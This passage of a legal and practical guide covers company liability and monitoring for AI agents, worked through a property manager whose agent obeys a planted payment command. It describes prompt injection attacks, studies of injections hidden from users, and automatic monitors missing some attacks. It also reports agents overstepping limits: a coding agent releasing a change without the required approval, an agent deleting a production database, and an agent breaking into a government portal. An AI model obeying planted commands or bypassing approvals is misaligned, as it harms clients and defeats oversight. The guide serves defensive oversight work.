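If only actual notice counted, a company could protect itself by never reading its logs. Constructive notice reduces this incentive, because the company is also responsible for what a reasonable review would have found. Some incentive remains, because a claimant has to prove what a review would have shown if the company never did one, whereas a company that did review its logs has often created that proof itself.

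The difference between knowing about a failure and carelessly missing it matters more when a claimant seeks punitive damages. In California, a tort claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud to get them, and malice can include a conscious disregard of other people's safety or rights. A company that read about the first theft and did nothing is therefore more exposed to punitive damages than one that failed to read about it.

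Companies may also worry that starting to monitor an agent creates a duty they did not have before. The Supreme Court of California addressed a similar concern about security guards in *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill*. A lower court had held in another case that a bar that voluntarily employs a guard assumes a duty to protect its customers, whether or not an assault is foreseeable. The supreme court did not accept such a broad rule and tied any assumed duty to what the business has actually undertaken to do. On that reasoning, a property manager that reviews payments each week has not undertaken to catch every planted command.

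The outcome of *Ann M.* gives companies a reason to check for failures and record them. The shopping centre had a standard practice of recording violent crimes, and the absence of any in its records before the attack helped it show that it had no notice. A property manager that regularly checks changed bank details and finds nothing wrong has similar evidence in its favour. A lack of recorded problems is much weaker evidence if nobody was responsible for recording them.

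A company that didn't look for stolen rent would probably still find out soon, because a landlord who has not received $18,000 will call to ask where it is. But a tenant whose passport the agent sent to a stranger may notice nothing for months. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive not to look for leaks of personal data, since their own records may be the only early sign of one.

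## Setting up reasonable monitoring

The property manager could not afford to check everything its agent does, and negligence law requires only reasonable care. A company therefore needs a way to decide how closely to monitor its agent and which precautions are worth their cost.

### Weighing a precaution against the loss

The best-known test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the lines that held the *Anna C* and five other barges to a pier. Soon afterwards the lines gave way and the barges drifted. A tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

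Judge Learned Hand wrote that there could be no general rule for when a barge needs an attendant. It depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Owners must take more care during a storm or in a crowded harbour because the danger is greater. But an attendant has to go ashore sometimes, and Hand wrote that the barge must not be his prison. The court required only that an attendant be aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for his absence.

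The barge's owner recovered in full for the collision, which the attendant could not have prevented, but lost a third of its claim for the sinking because the attendant could have called for help. Monitoring an AI agent can be worthwhile for the same reason. Even if a reviewer cannot stop the agent from obeying a planted command, they may still have time to stop the resulting payment.

Under the formula, a company should compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, which is usually less than the total expected loss. The company must also count harm to other people in full. If the landlord loses $18,000 and the management contract caps the property manager's liability at $5,000, the property manager must still count $18,000.

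Courts rarely have exact figures, and a jury usually just decides what a reasonable company would have done. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula also fails when people cannot check what an AI system produces. If a hospital uses a model because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden of verifying each result is effectively infinite. The property manager can check more easily, with a short phone call to ask the landlord whether the new account is theirs.

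### What other companies do

The property manager might argue that its competitors do not call landlords either. The same court addressed a similar argument in a 1932 decision, also by Hand, which Whitney reproduces at length in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio reports had forecast worsening weather, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the reports because their only radios belonged to the crews and did not work.

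Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had not departed from any general custom. The court still held the tugs liable, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

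This works against the property manager, because people were phoning to confirm new bank details long before AI agents existed. A court would have less reason to fault a company for lacking a monitoring product released last month that few others had tried.

### The property manager's figures

Suppose thieves have discovered the company and now send it 50 hostile messages a month, rather than the 50 a year in the records it searched after the first theft. If the agent obeys 2% of them and each failure costs $18,000, the expected loss is 50 × 0.02 × $18,000, or $18,000 a month. The company considers three precautions:

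| Precaution | Monthly cost | Share of failures stopped | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the landlord about each of 200 bank-detail changes, at $12 a call | $2,400 | 90% | $16,200 | $13,800 saved |
| Have a person read all 40,000 messages, at $1 each | $40,000 | 100% at best | $18,000 at most | At least $22,000 lost |
| Have a person read a random 2% of messages, at $1 each | $800 | 2% at best | $360 at most | At least $440 lost |

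On these figures, a company must make the calls to avoid being negligent, but it does not have to read every message. Calling costs much less than reading every message because the company calls only for the 200 actions that can move a landlord's money to a new account.

The calls pay for themselves if, without them, the agent would misdirect at least one payment about every seven months. With 50 hostile messages a month, that means obeying about 0.3% of them. If the agent obeyed only 0.1%, the rate Anthropic reports for one attempt against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the expected loss would be $900 a month and the calls would cost more than they saved.

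The company would be unwise to rely on the lower rate after a theft, since its own records are consistent with any rate from 0.05% to 11%. The calculation also leaves out forged letters and ordinary mistakes, which the same calls would catch.

Once the calls are in place, the remaining expected loss is $1,800 a month. The company should compare the cost of any further precaution with that amount, so a second check that costs $3,000 a month would be hard to justify for payments alone.

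### Matching oversight to the action

IMDA's working group accepted that meaningful human review is harder to sustain as agents become faster and their work more complex. It suggested that deployers could use graduated oversight, in which people authorise the more significant decisions while the company monitors routine, low-risk tasks and intervenes only in exceptional cases. The group also recognised that constantly watching a general-purpose agent for unexpected behaviour could be a large burden on its user.

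The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the most detailed official advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an agent that pays rent. The advice is not binding, but a landlord could offer it as evidence of what careful companies do. If the agent only prepares a change of bank details for a person to confirm, the property manager could reply that the task is low-risk. The manager could not make that argument if the agent made the change alone.

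Where a written rule already requires monitoring, the company must do at least what the rule says. The choices below are those that remain.

### What to log

The agencies recommend recording users' prompts and the agent's tool calls, retrieved information, reasoning, decisions and actions. They also warn that such logs become so large and repetitive that anything important is hard to find. The property manager could keep the full log for investigations and a much shorter register for daily use. Each month the register would list about 200 changes to bank details, each with the old and new account numbers, the message the agent was reading, and who confirmed the change.

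The agent should not be able to edit either record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They also describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The log looks normal because a trusted agent performed every action. A useful register must therefore show both where the instruction came from and which account carried it out.

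The agent's own report of its work is a poor substitute for a log. In August 2026, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, examined whether a user could learn of a successful prompt injection from the agent's final reply. They used a simulated environment with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and tested four models on 949 combinations of a user's task and a planted one. A language model then judged whether each reply revealed what the agent had done for the attacker. With an attack designed to stay hidden, and no defences, they found these rates:

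| Model | Runs in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which it obeyed and the reply showed no trace | Share of successful attacks that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

Even an older attack that was not designed to stay hidden succeeded without a trace in 9.8% to 34.7% of runs, depending on the model.

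All four models are old, and current ones obey planted commands far less often. The tests also covered only single exchanges, and a user might notice something wrong later in a longer conversation. Still, the forbidden action appeared in the record of tool calls but not in the reply, which matters for monitoring however often agents obey. If the property manager's staff read only the agent's daily summary, they could miss the changed bank details, which the register would show.

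A company also cannot treat a lack of warnings from its agent as evidence that nobody has tried to misdirect it. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with working tools. It used the complete record of what each agent did to score separately whether the agent avoided harm and whether it recognised the attack. Agents that avoided harm often had not recognised the attack.

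### Which actions need approval

An approval gate stops the agent until a person or a fixed check confirms the action. The property manager should put one on changes to bank details and on the first payment to a new account. Sorting mail needs no gate, because staff can easily correct a misfiled message.

The approval gate has to be outside the agent's control. A member of IMDA's group described a real coding agent that needed the head of engineering to approve a software change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the change without him. In the group's hypothetical case, Alice had told her assistant to ask before any high-impact action. The assistant recognised that breaking into the cloud service was one, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. Both agents were able to proceed without an answer. The property manager's payment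 system should refuse to use a new account number until someone in the accounts department has confirmed it, whatever the agent has decided.

The clerk who confirms a new account number should also rely on information that the attacker did not supply. The account number will match the attachment because the attacker supplied both. The clerk should call a telephone number that the company had on file before the message arrived, and the agent should not be able to change the number on file.

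### How human approval fails

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure does not by itself show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at proposals that require a real decision.

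A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval.

Anthropic then tested how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

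Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it was promoting the automatic check and users get more work done without interruptions. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so people guarding their own company's money might do better. Low stakes less easily explain the decline over a session, since the testers had equally little at stake at the beginning.

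The property manager's 90% catch rate therefore depends on what its staff do. If they merely clicked "approve" and caught 13.6% of bad changes, the 200 monthly checks would prevent $2,448 of losses and cost $2,400, at $12 each. If they caught 5%, the checks would prevent only $900 of losses. A telephone call should work better because the clerk has to get an answer from the landlord and cannot complete the task just by clicking "approve".

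Research on other kinds of automation also suggests that people are unreliable monitors. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Htin cites a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire, although half of them had just seen it guide people badly. People also become worse at noticing problems after long periods of watching a system that usually works, which psychologists call vigilance decrement. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle was malfunctioning.

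Htin proposes that companies give reviewers active tasks, show them when a system is uncertain, and train them on its failures. Of these, active tasks have the most support. Training may help, but a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which Htin cites, found automation bias in both experts and beginners and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. A company that responds to a theft by telling its staff to be more careful has probably not reduced P by much.

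Htin also warns that an ineffective human reviewer becomes a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme. In a civil claim, the company is less likely to escape liability, because it is vicariously liable for a clerk who carelessly skips the call. The landlord can also argue that the company was careless to rely on a check it had reason to know would fail.

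### What to sample

Random sampling measures common problems well but is poor at finding rare ones. If the property manager reviews a random 2% of messages and the agent fails once a month, the sample has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.98¹²) of including at least one of the year's twelve failures. The company would probably read 9,600 messages that year without finding a failure, and might wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

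Sampling is more useful for checking the people who operate the gate. Suppose staff have begun to skip a fifth of the calls. If a manager picks ten confirmed changes at random and asks those landlords whether anyone telephoned, the chance of discovering at least one skipped call is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The ten extra calls, at $12 each, cost $120. The manager could also insert a few harmless false requests each month and count how many the staff catch, much as Anthropic's vendor did. This would replace the assumed 90% with a measured rate and provide useful evidence in court.

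How often the company reviews its sample should depend on how long it has to undo a mistake. IMDA's group gave the example of a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. It can't negotiate that right with a thief, so a weekly review of rent payments would mostly find stolen money that was already gone.

### What automatic checks to run

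The simplest automatic checks are fixed rules. The property manager's software can compare every changed account with the list of confirmed requests each day, and stop the payment if two unrelated landlords have the same account number. Such rules cost little to run, and text in an attachment can't override them. However, they catch only the problems that someone thought to write a rule for.

A second language model can look for less predictable problems by inspecting incoming text or by judging whether each action fits the user's request. Anthropic's automatic check does both. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with the check switched on, in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, and none succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable automatic reviewer, followed the injected instructions in 5.83% of attempts.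 The attacks originally targeted an older Claude model, so the results do not show how well the check would work against an attacker who had studied it.

In a harder test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic's check missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Lee and colleagues also found that defences reduced successful attacks without eliminating them. With a filter on incoming text, their four models still obeyed the hidden attack in 6.6% to 12.4% of runs. With a check on whether each action served the user's task, they obeyed it in 4.0% to 20.2%.

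These rates do not justify relying on an automatic check alone for an irreversible payment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. For ordinary actions, an imperfect automatic check may be better than a tired human reviewer, so a court that required human review of every action could make clients less safe.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another. Independence matters because two checks built on the same model may miss the same attack. A rule that compares account numbers and a model that reads messages are less likely to both miss it.

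### Who reads the alarms, and how fast

Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agent receives 40,000 messages a month, 50 of them hostile, and the filter flags 90% of hostile messages and 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 445 alarms a month, of which only 45 would be real. The agent would have obeyed about one of those 45 messages. Someone who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 37 hours a month to review them all, and would soon have the same problem as the testers who approved dangerous commands.

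The company can reduce the number of alerts by alerting a person only when a flagged message leads to a consequential action, such as changing an account number. It can keep the other flags in the log to help show how often thieves are trying. The agencies recommend prioritizing cases where an automatic safeguard intervened or a human reviewer refused an action.

The company must assign someone to read these alerts and authorize them to stop a payment without first finding a director. An alert is of little use if the person reading it can only forward it to the software supplier. A deputy should cover absences. In separate advice of July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists a way to interrupt or halt the agent alongside live monitoring, alerts and logs.

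No court has set a response time for an AI agent's alarms. For payments, the sensible deadline is when the money leaves. If the property manager sends rent at four o'clock each afternoon, someone must resolve the day's alerts before then, and the system should hold any payment with an unresolved alert. The agencies similarly advise setting agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. Holding a payment might mean the landlord receives the rent a day late, which is usually a much smaller harm than losing it.

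A small company need not employ someone to watch its agent process messages at night or on weekends. *Carroll Towing* required an attendant only during working hours, partly because that was when other crews were moving the barges. The property manager can let its agent sort mail overnight while preventing it from changing bank details until the accounts department opens. If it allows those changes at any hour, it will struggle to justify monitoring them only during working hours.

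### When the harm is a leak of records

Calling landlords about their bank details does not stop the agent from sending a tenant's passport to a stranger. The company also has to check any address not already on file before the agent sends documents there. If the agent sends tenants' documents to 40 such addresses a month, checking each at $12 would cost $480.

The loss from leaked records is harder to estimate than the loss from a missing payment. If each leaked record costs the tenant $200 to put right and the agent can open 3,000 tenants' files, a failure could cost anywhere from $200 for one record to $600,000 for all of them. If the agent obeys one planted command a month and one in fifty of those commands exposes every file, the expected loss from these large leaks is $12,000 a month. A gate that stopped 90% of them would avoid $10,800 of that. If the agent could leak only one record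 at a time, the expected loss would be at most $200 a month, and the same gate would cost more than it saved.

The company can therefore achieve more by limiting L than by watching for leaks. If its software limits the agent to five tenants' files per task, a single failure costs at most $1,000 on the same assumptions. Staff would have to approve the occasional task that needs more. This limit works even if every filter misses the planted command and no one reads the alarms.

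A bank can sometimes recall a payment if someone acts quickly, but a leaked passport number can't be taken back, so checking documents before they go out is more useful than detecting a leak afterwards. Late detection still helps, because a tenant who learns of the leak can replace the passport and watch for fraud. Since tenants are unlikely to notice a leak, the company should compare outgoing documents with tenants' requests every day, even in months when nobody complains.

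## Responding to the first failure

Suppose the property manager's agent pays the $18,000 to a thief on Monday afternoon, and the landlord calls on Tuesday morning to ask where the rent is. Whether or not a court would later treat this failure as notice, the company has to act before it knows the cause, because the thief may already be trying again.

### Stopping the loss

The company should call its bank first and ask it to recall the payment. Thieves usually move stolen money on quickly, so the company could lose the whole sum if it spends the morning looking for the cause.

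Next, the company should remove the agent's permission to change bank details and hold every payment to an account the agent has recently changed. Staff can handle changes to bank details for now, since 200 a month is about ten each working day, which costs $120 a day at $12 a call. The planted command may have done more than divert the rent, so the agent should also stop sending documents to addresses not on file. It can keep sorting mail if it cannot act on what it reads. The company can decide later how long to keep these limits.

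The company has to make these changes in the payment and mail systems, because telling the agent to stop only adds text that the model may or may not follow.

The company should then cancel every credential the agent could have used or revealed, such as passwords and access tokens. These include any that staff left in the mail and shared folders the agent can search. The company should store the replacements where the agent cannot read them.

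### Access and recovery at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows why a company must look beyond the credentials it meant to give the agent. The agent is not known to have followed an untrusted instruction, so the case is evidence only about containment.

The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token the agent found for one purpose, adding and removing web domains, and would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete the live database.

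PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, partly disputes this account. Crane says that Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that it did, but concedes that customers could not easily tell which token to choose. On either account, PocketOS did not know what its own token could do. A company containing a failure should therefore ask the issuer of each credential what the credential permits, and not assume that its permissions match the purpose it was created for.

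The deletion also seemed to destroy the recent backups. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old, and Crane spent the Saturday helping car-rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway had recovered it by April 27, three days after the deletion, according to a message from Crane in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

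Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so it is good evidence of the disruption but overstates the permanent loss. A company in his position should keep rebuilt records separate from the originals, which may be recovered later. It should also know in advance whom to call at each supplier. Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but only by posting publicly on X.

Railway (2026) has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions requested through its programming interface, which deletions requested through its dashboard already had. The property manager's payments had no such delay, so it had to call the bank first.

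### Preserving the evidence

The company should export the agent's settings before anyone changes them, unless this would delay the call to the bank. It needs the original message and attachment, the full log of the task, the agent's standing instructions, its tools and permissions, and any filter settings. It must also suspend automatic deletion of these records. Neither the agent nor anyone who might have misused it should have access to the copies, because the company has not yet ruled out a dishonest employee.

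The company should record the exact model version, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A test on the new model would then reveal little about why the old one followed the untrusted instruction. The company should also ask the developer in writing to keep its logs, which the developer may otherwise delete on a fixed schedule.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a similar rule for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

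### Searching for other failures and tracing the instruction

A company that finds one failure should look for others. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had started that review because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in a separate incident.

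Landlords notice missing rent sooner than tenants notice leaked documents, so the property manager can search a shorter period for missing rent than for leaks. It can start by calling about each of the last month's 200 changes to bank details, which would cost $2,400, but it should check a full year of outgoing documents for leaks. Software can also search the year's 480,000 messages for text resembling the attachment. The company should not use an agent that can send mail or make payments for this search, because that agent would be reading the same hostile messages.

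An investigator works backwards from the changed account number to find how the instruction arrived. The log should record which tool call changed the number, which message the agent was reading at the time, and who sent it. If the message came from the landlord's real e-mail account, a thief may control that e-mail account, and the landlord may have to share the loss.

One named person should decide whether the agent stays in use. Otherwise, the department using the agent may assume that the software supplier has fixed the problem, while the supplier waits for instructions. This person needs the authority to overrule that department, and the affected action should stay disabled until they put a decision in writing.

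### Whom to tell, and by when

| Who must hear | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord | Loss of the landlord's money | Promptly, under the contract and agency law |
| The developer | Whatever the contract specifies | As the contract specifies; the same day is sensible |
| Data protection authority (GDPR, Article 33) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
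| The people whose data are involved (GDPR, Article 34) | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| The provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority (AI Act, Article 26) | A serious incident with a high-risk system | Immediately, from December 2, 2027 at the earliest |
| The authority, from the provider (AI Act, Article 73) | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

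The property manager is usually the landlord's agent in the legal sense. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, the principal would want. The company should telephone the landlord with this news, using a number already on file, because an e-mail might go to the thief. It should also tell the developer quickly, because the developer may be able to warn other customers who run the same product.

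Under the GDPR, an individual landlord's altered account number and a tenant's leaked passport count as personal data breaches. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, considers a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If a clerk finds the planted command at noon on Tuesday, the company has until noon on Friday to report the breach. Article 33 allows the company to supply information in stages, so it can report before finishing its investigation. It must give reasons if it reports late, and must document even the breaches it does not have to report.

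American states have their own laws on data breaches. Since January 1, 2026, California has generally required companies to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. The requirement would cover the tenant's passport number if it was leaked along with the tenant's name and neither was encrypted.

The dates in the AI Act are harder to work out. Under the European Union's *Article 113* (2024), as amended, the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026. But the amendments postponed Article 26 and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The better reading is that the provider of a hiring agent has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2, 2027, because the agent does not yet count as high-risk. However, Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the reporting duty as already in force for AI in some regulated products,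 including medical devices. This seems to conflict with Article 113, which postpones the classification of those systems to August 2, 2028, but their makers would be prudent to report anyway.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent that sent applicants' records to a stranger could fall into the last category. The stolen rent would not have to be reported under Article 73, whatever the amount, because an agent built only to pay rent is not high-risk. Under Article 26, a deployer that cannot reach the provider after a serious incident must itself follow the reporting rules in Article 73.

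### Why the Australian government heard so late

OpenAI had asked the agent involved in the Medicare breach to research medical spending, and the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. Nothing published suggests that an untrusted instruction caused the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dates the breach to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI's security team took about eight weeks to document the breach, and the company took another four to tell anyone in the Australian government. Better monitoring might have shortened the first eight weeks, but once the breach was documented, OpenAI could have sent the government a short message at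 any time. Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that it conceded to Australian lawmakers on October 6 that it had handled the incident badly. OpenAI could have shared its early findings and labelled them as provisional, because the agency could not repair a weakness it did not know about. Waiting for a full account is understandable, though, since early findings are often wrong.

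OpenAI caused further delay by e-mailing the notice to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, Services Australia, first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the e-mail. The government was responsible for part of that delay, but a company reporting a failure should still call someone responsible and ask them to confirm they have read the notice.

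### How the response becomes evidence

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence partly protects companies that worry that repairing an agent will look like admitting it was unsafe. If the property manager requires telephone calls after the theft, the first landlord cannot use that change to prove that the company was negligent before it. The landlord can use the change for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company denies that a call was feasible, showing that it was.

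An $18,000 dispute would normally go to a state court, because federal courts hear ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. Many states, including California in section 1151 of its Evidence Code, have a rule similar to Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which bars using fixes made after a harm to prove negligence.

Rule 407 helps the company less against the second landlord, because it covers only measures taken after the injury in question. A repair made between the two thefts falls outside the rule, so the second landlord could use it to show that the company understood the danger and had a remedy, perhaps one it applied to only some accounts. Delaying the repair would still be unwise, since doing nothing after the first theft would look much worse.

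The investigation has less legal protection than the repair. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that Rule 407 did not exclude a manufacturer's analysis of an accident merely because such analyses often lead to repairs. A company can sometimes keep a report confidential by having lawyers commission it for litigation. But after Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an outside investigator's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. Staff should therefore write down what they find and avoid guessing about blame.

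A claimant can use earlier incidents to prove notice even if they differ somewhat from the later one. In *Benedi v. McNeil-P.P.C.* (1995), a man whose liver failed after he took Tylenol while regularly drinking wine relied on earlier reports of similar injuries. The federal appeals court said that earlier incidents can be less similar when they are used to prove notice than when they are used to prove negligence. So the second landlord could rely on the first theft even if the two attachments were worded differently.

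Deleting logs can damage a company's defence, depending on why the company deleted them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. The court can also tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Some state courts allow this presumption without proof of intent. In *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015), New York's highest court allowed it after negligent destruction if the other side shows that the records were relevant.

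The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company should reasonably expect a lawsuit. For the property manager, that is probably Tuesday morning, when a client reports $18,000 missing. A routine deletion on Wednesday would be hard to defend, though it might have been excusable on Sunday, before the client's report.

### Whether the agent's written reasoning proves the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion at PocketOS. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing".

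An agent's own explanation of a failure is weak evidence of the cause. When someone questions a model afterwards, it produces a plausible answer from the text in front of it, which includes the record of the disaster and an accusing question. It has no separate memory of why it chose the action. Parts of the answer are still useful because people can check them. For example, the log can show whether anyone asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, which it admitted it had not done.

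Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, but it can omit what influenced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and a multiple-choice question is simpler than a payment task. Even so, if the attachment does not appear in an agent's reasoning, the company cannot conclude that it had no effect. Some developers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit more.

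A controlled replay is a better test. The company runs the preserved version of the agent on copies of the same records, with a payment tool that moves no money, and repeats the task with and without the planted command. Suppose the agent changes the bank details in 6 of 20 runs with the command and in none of 20 without it. If the command made no difference, all six changes would occur in the runs with the command only about 1% of the time. This result would be good evidence that the command caused the change, whatever the agent wrote. The replay works only if the company kept the settings and can still run the same model.

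American courts do not usually treat purely machine-generated output as hearsay, because hearsay is a statement by a person. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), for example, a federal appeals court held that data from a laboratory's blood-testing machines were not hearsay. Any dispute over an agent's reasoning would therefore mainly concern its reliability. The landlord could use the text to show what the log recorded and when, but would need the replay or an expert to prove the cause.

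### The record one week after the payment

By the following Monday, the property manager should hold a file that someone outside the company could follow without asking the staff for help:

| Part of the file | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Payment | The $18,000, the old and new account numbers, the time of the transfer, the call to the bank and its answer |
| Source | The original message and attachment, the sender's details, and whether the landlord's e-mail account was compromised |
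| Agent | The model version, instructions, tools, permissions, filter settings and full log from the day of the payment |
| Containment | Each permission removed and each credential cancelled, with the time and the person responsible |
| Search | The period and method, the 50 hostile messages found in the year's records, the one the agent obeyed, and any records nobody could check |
| Cause | The results of the replay, kept apart from the agent's own explanation |
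| Notices | When the company became aware, whom it told and when, copies of each notice, and the reasons for any it did not send |
| Decision | Who decided what the agent may still do, on what evidence, and when they will review it |

Some entries in the file will turn out to be wrong, especially those about the cause. The company should correct them by adding new, dated entries and keeping the originals, because a judge will ask what the company knew on each day, and a file that staff have rewritten won't show that.

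## Correcting the agent and testing the correction

An employer whose clerk falls for a forged letter can send the clerk on a course. After the theft, the property manager's director may want the same for the agent and ask the supplier to "retrain" it. Strictly, retraining means changing the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A deployer usually cannot do that, because the developer keeps the model on its own computers. But a deployer can change much of what surrounds the model:

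| Correction | Who can make it | Likely cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the agent's instructions | Deployer | The agent may ignore genuine requests |
| Add a filter for planted commands | Deployer or builder of the product | The filter blocks some genuine messages |
| Move to a newer model | Deployer, if the product offers a choice | Higher price, changed behaviour |
| Fine-tune the model | Anyone with an open model; otherwise only customers whose developer sells the service | The agent completes fewer ordinary tasks |
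| Cut permissions | Deployer | Staff take back some of the work |
| Redesign the system so that outside text cannot choose actions | Builder, or a deployer with its own engineers | The agent struggles when its next step depends on what a message says |

### Instructions and filters

The easiest correction is to rewrite the agent's instructions. The company tells the agent to follow only the user's request and to ignore commands in anything else it reads, and the software repeats this after every document. The software can also mark outside text as untrusted, or have a model rewrite it in neutral language before the agent reads it.

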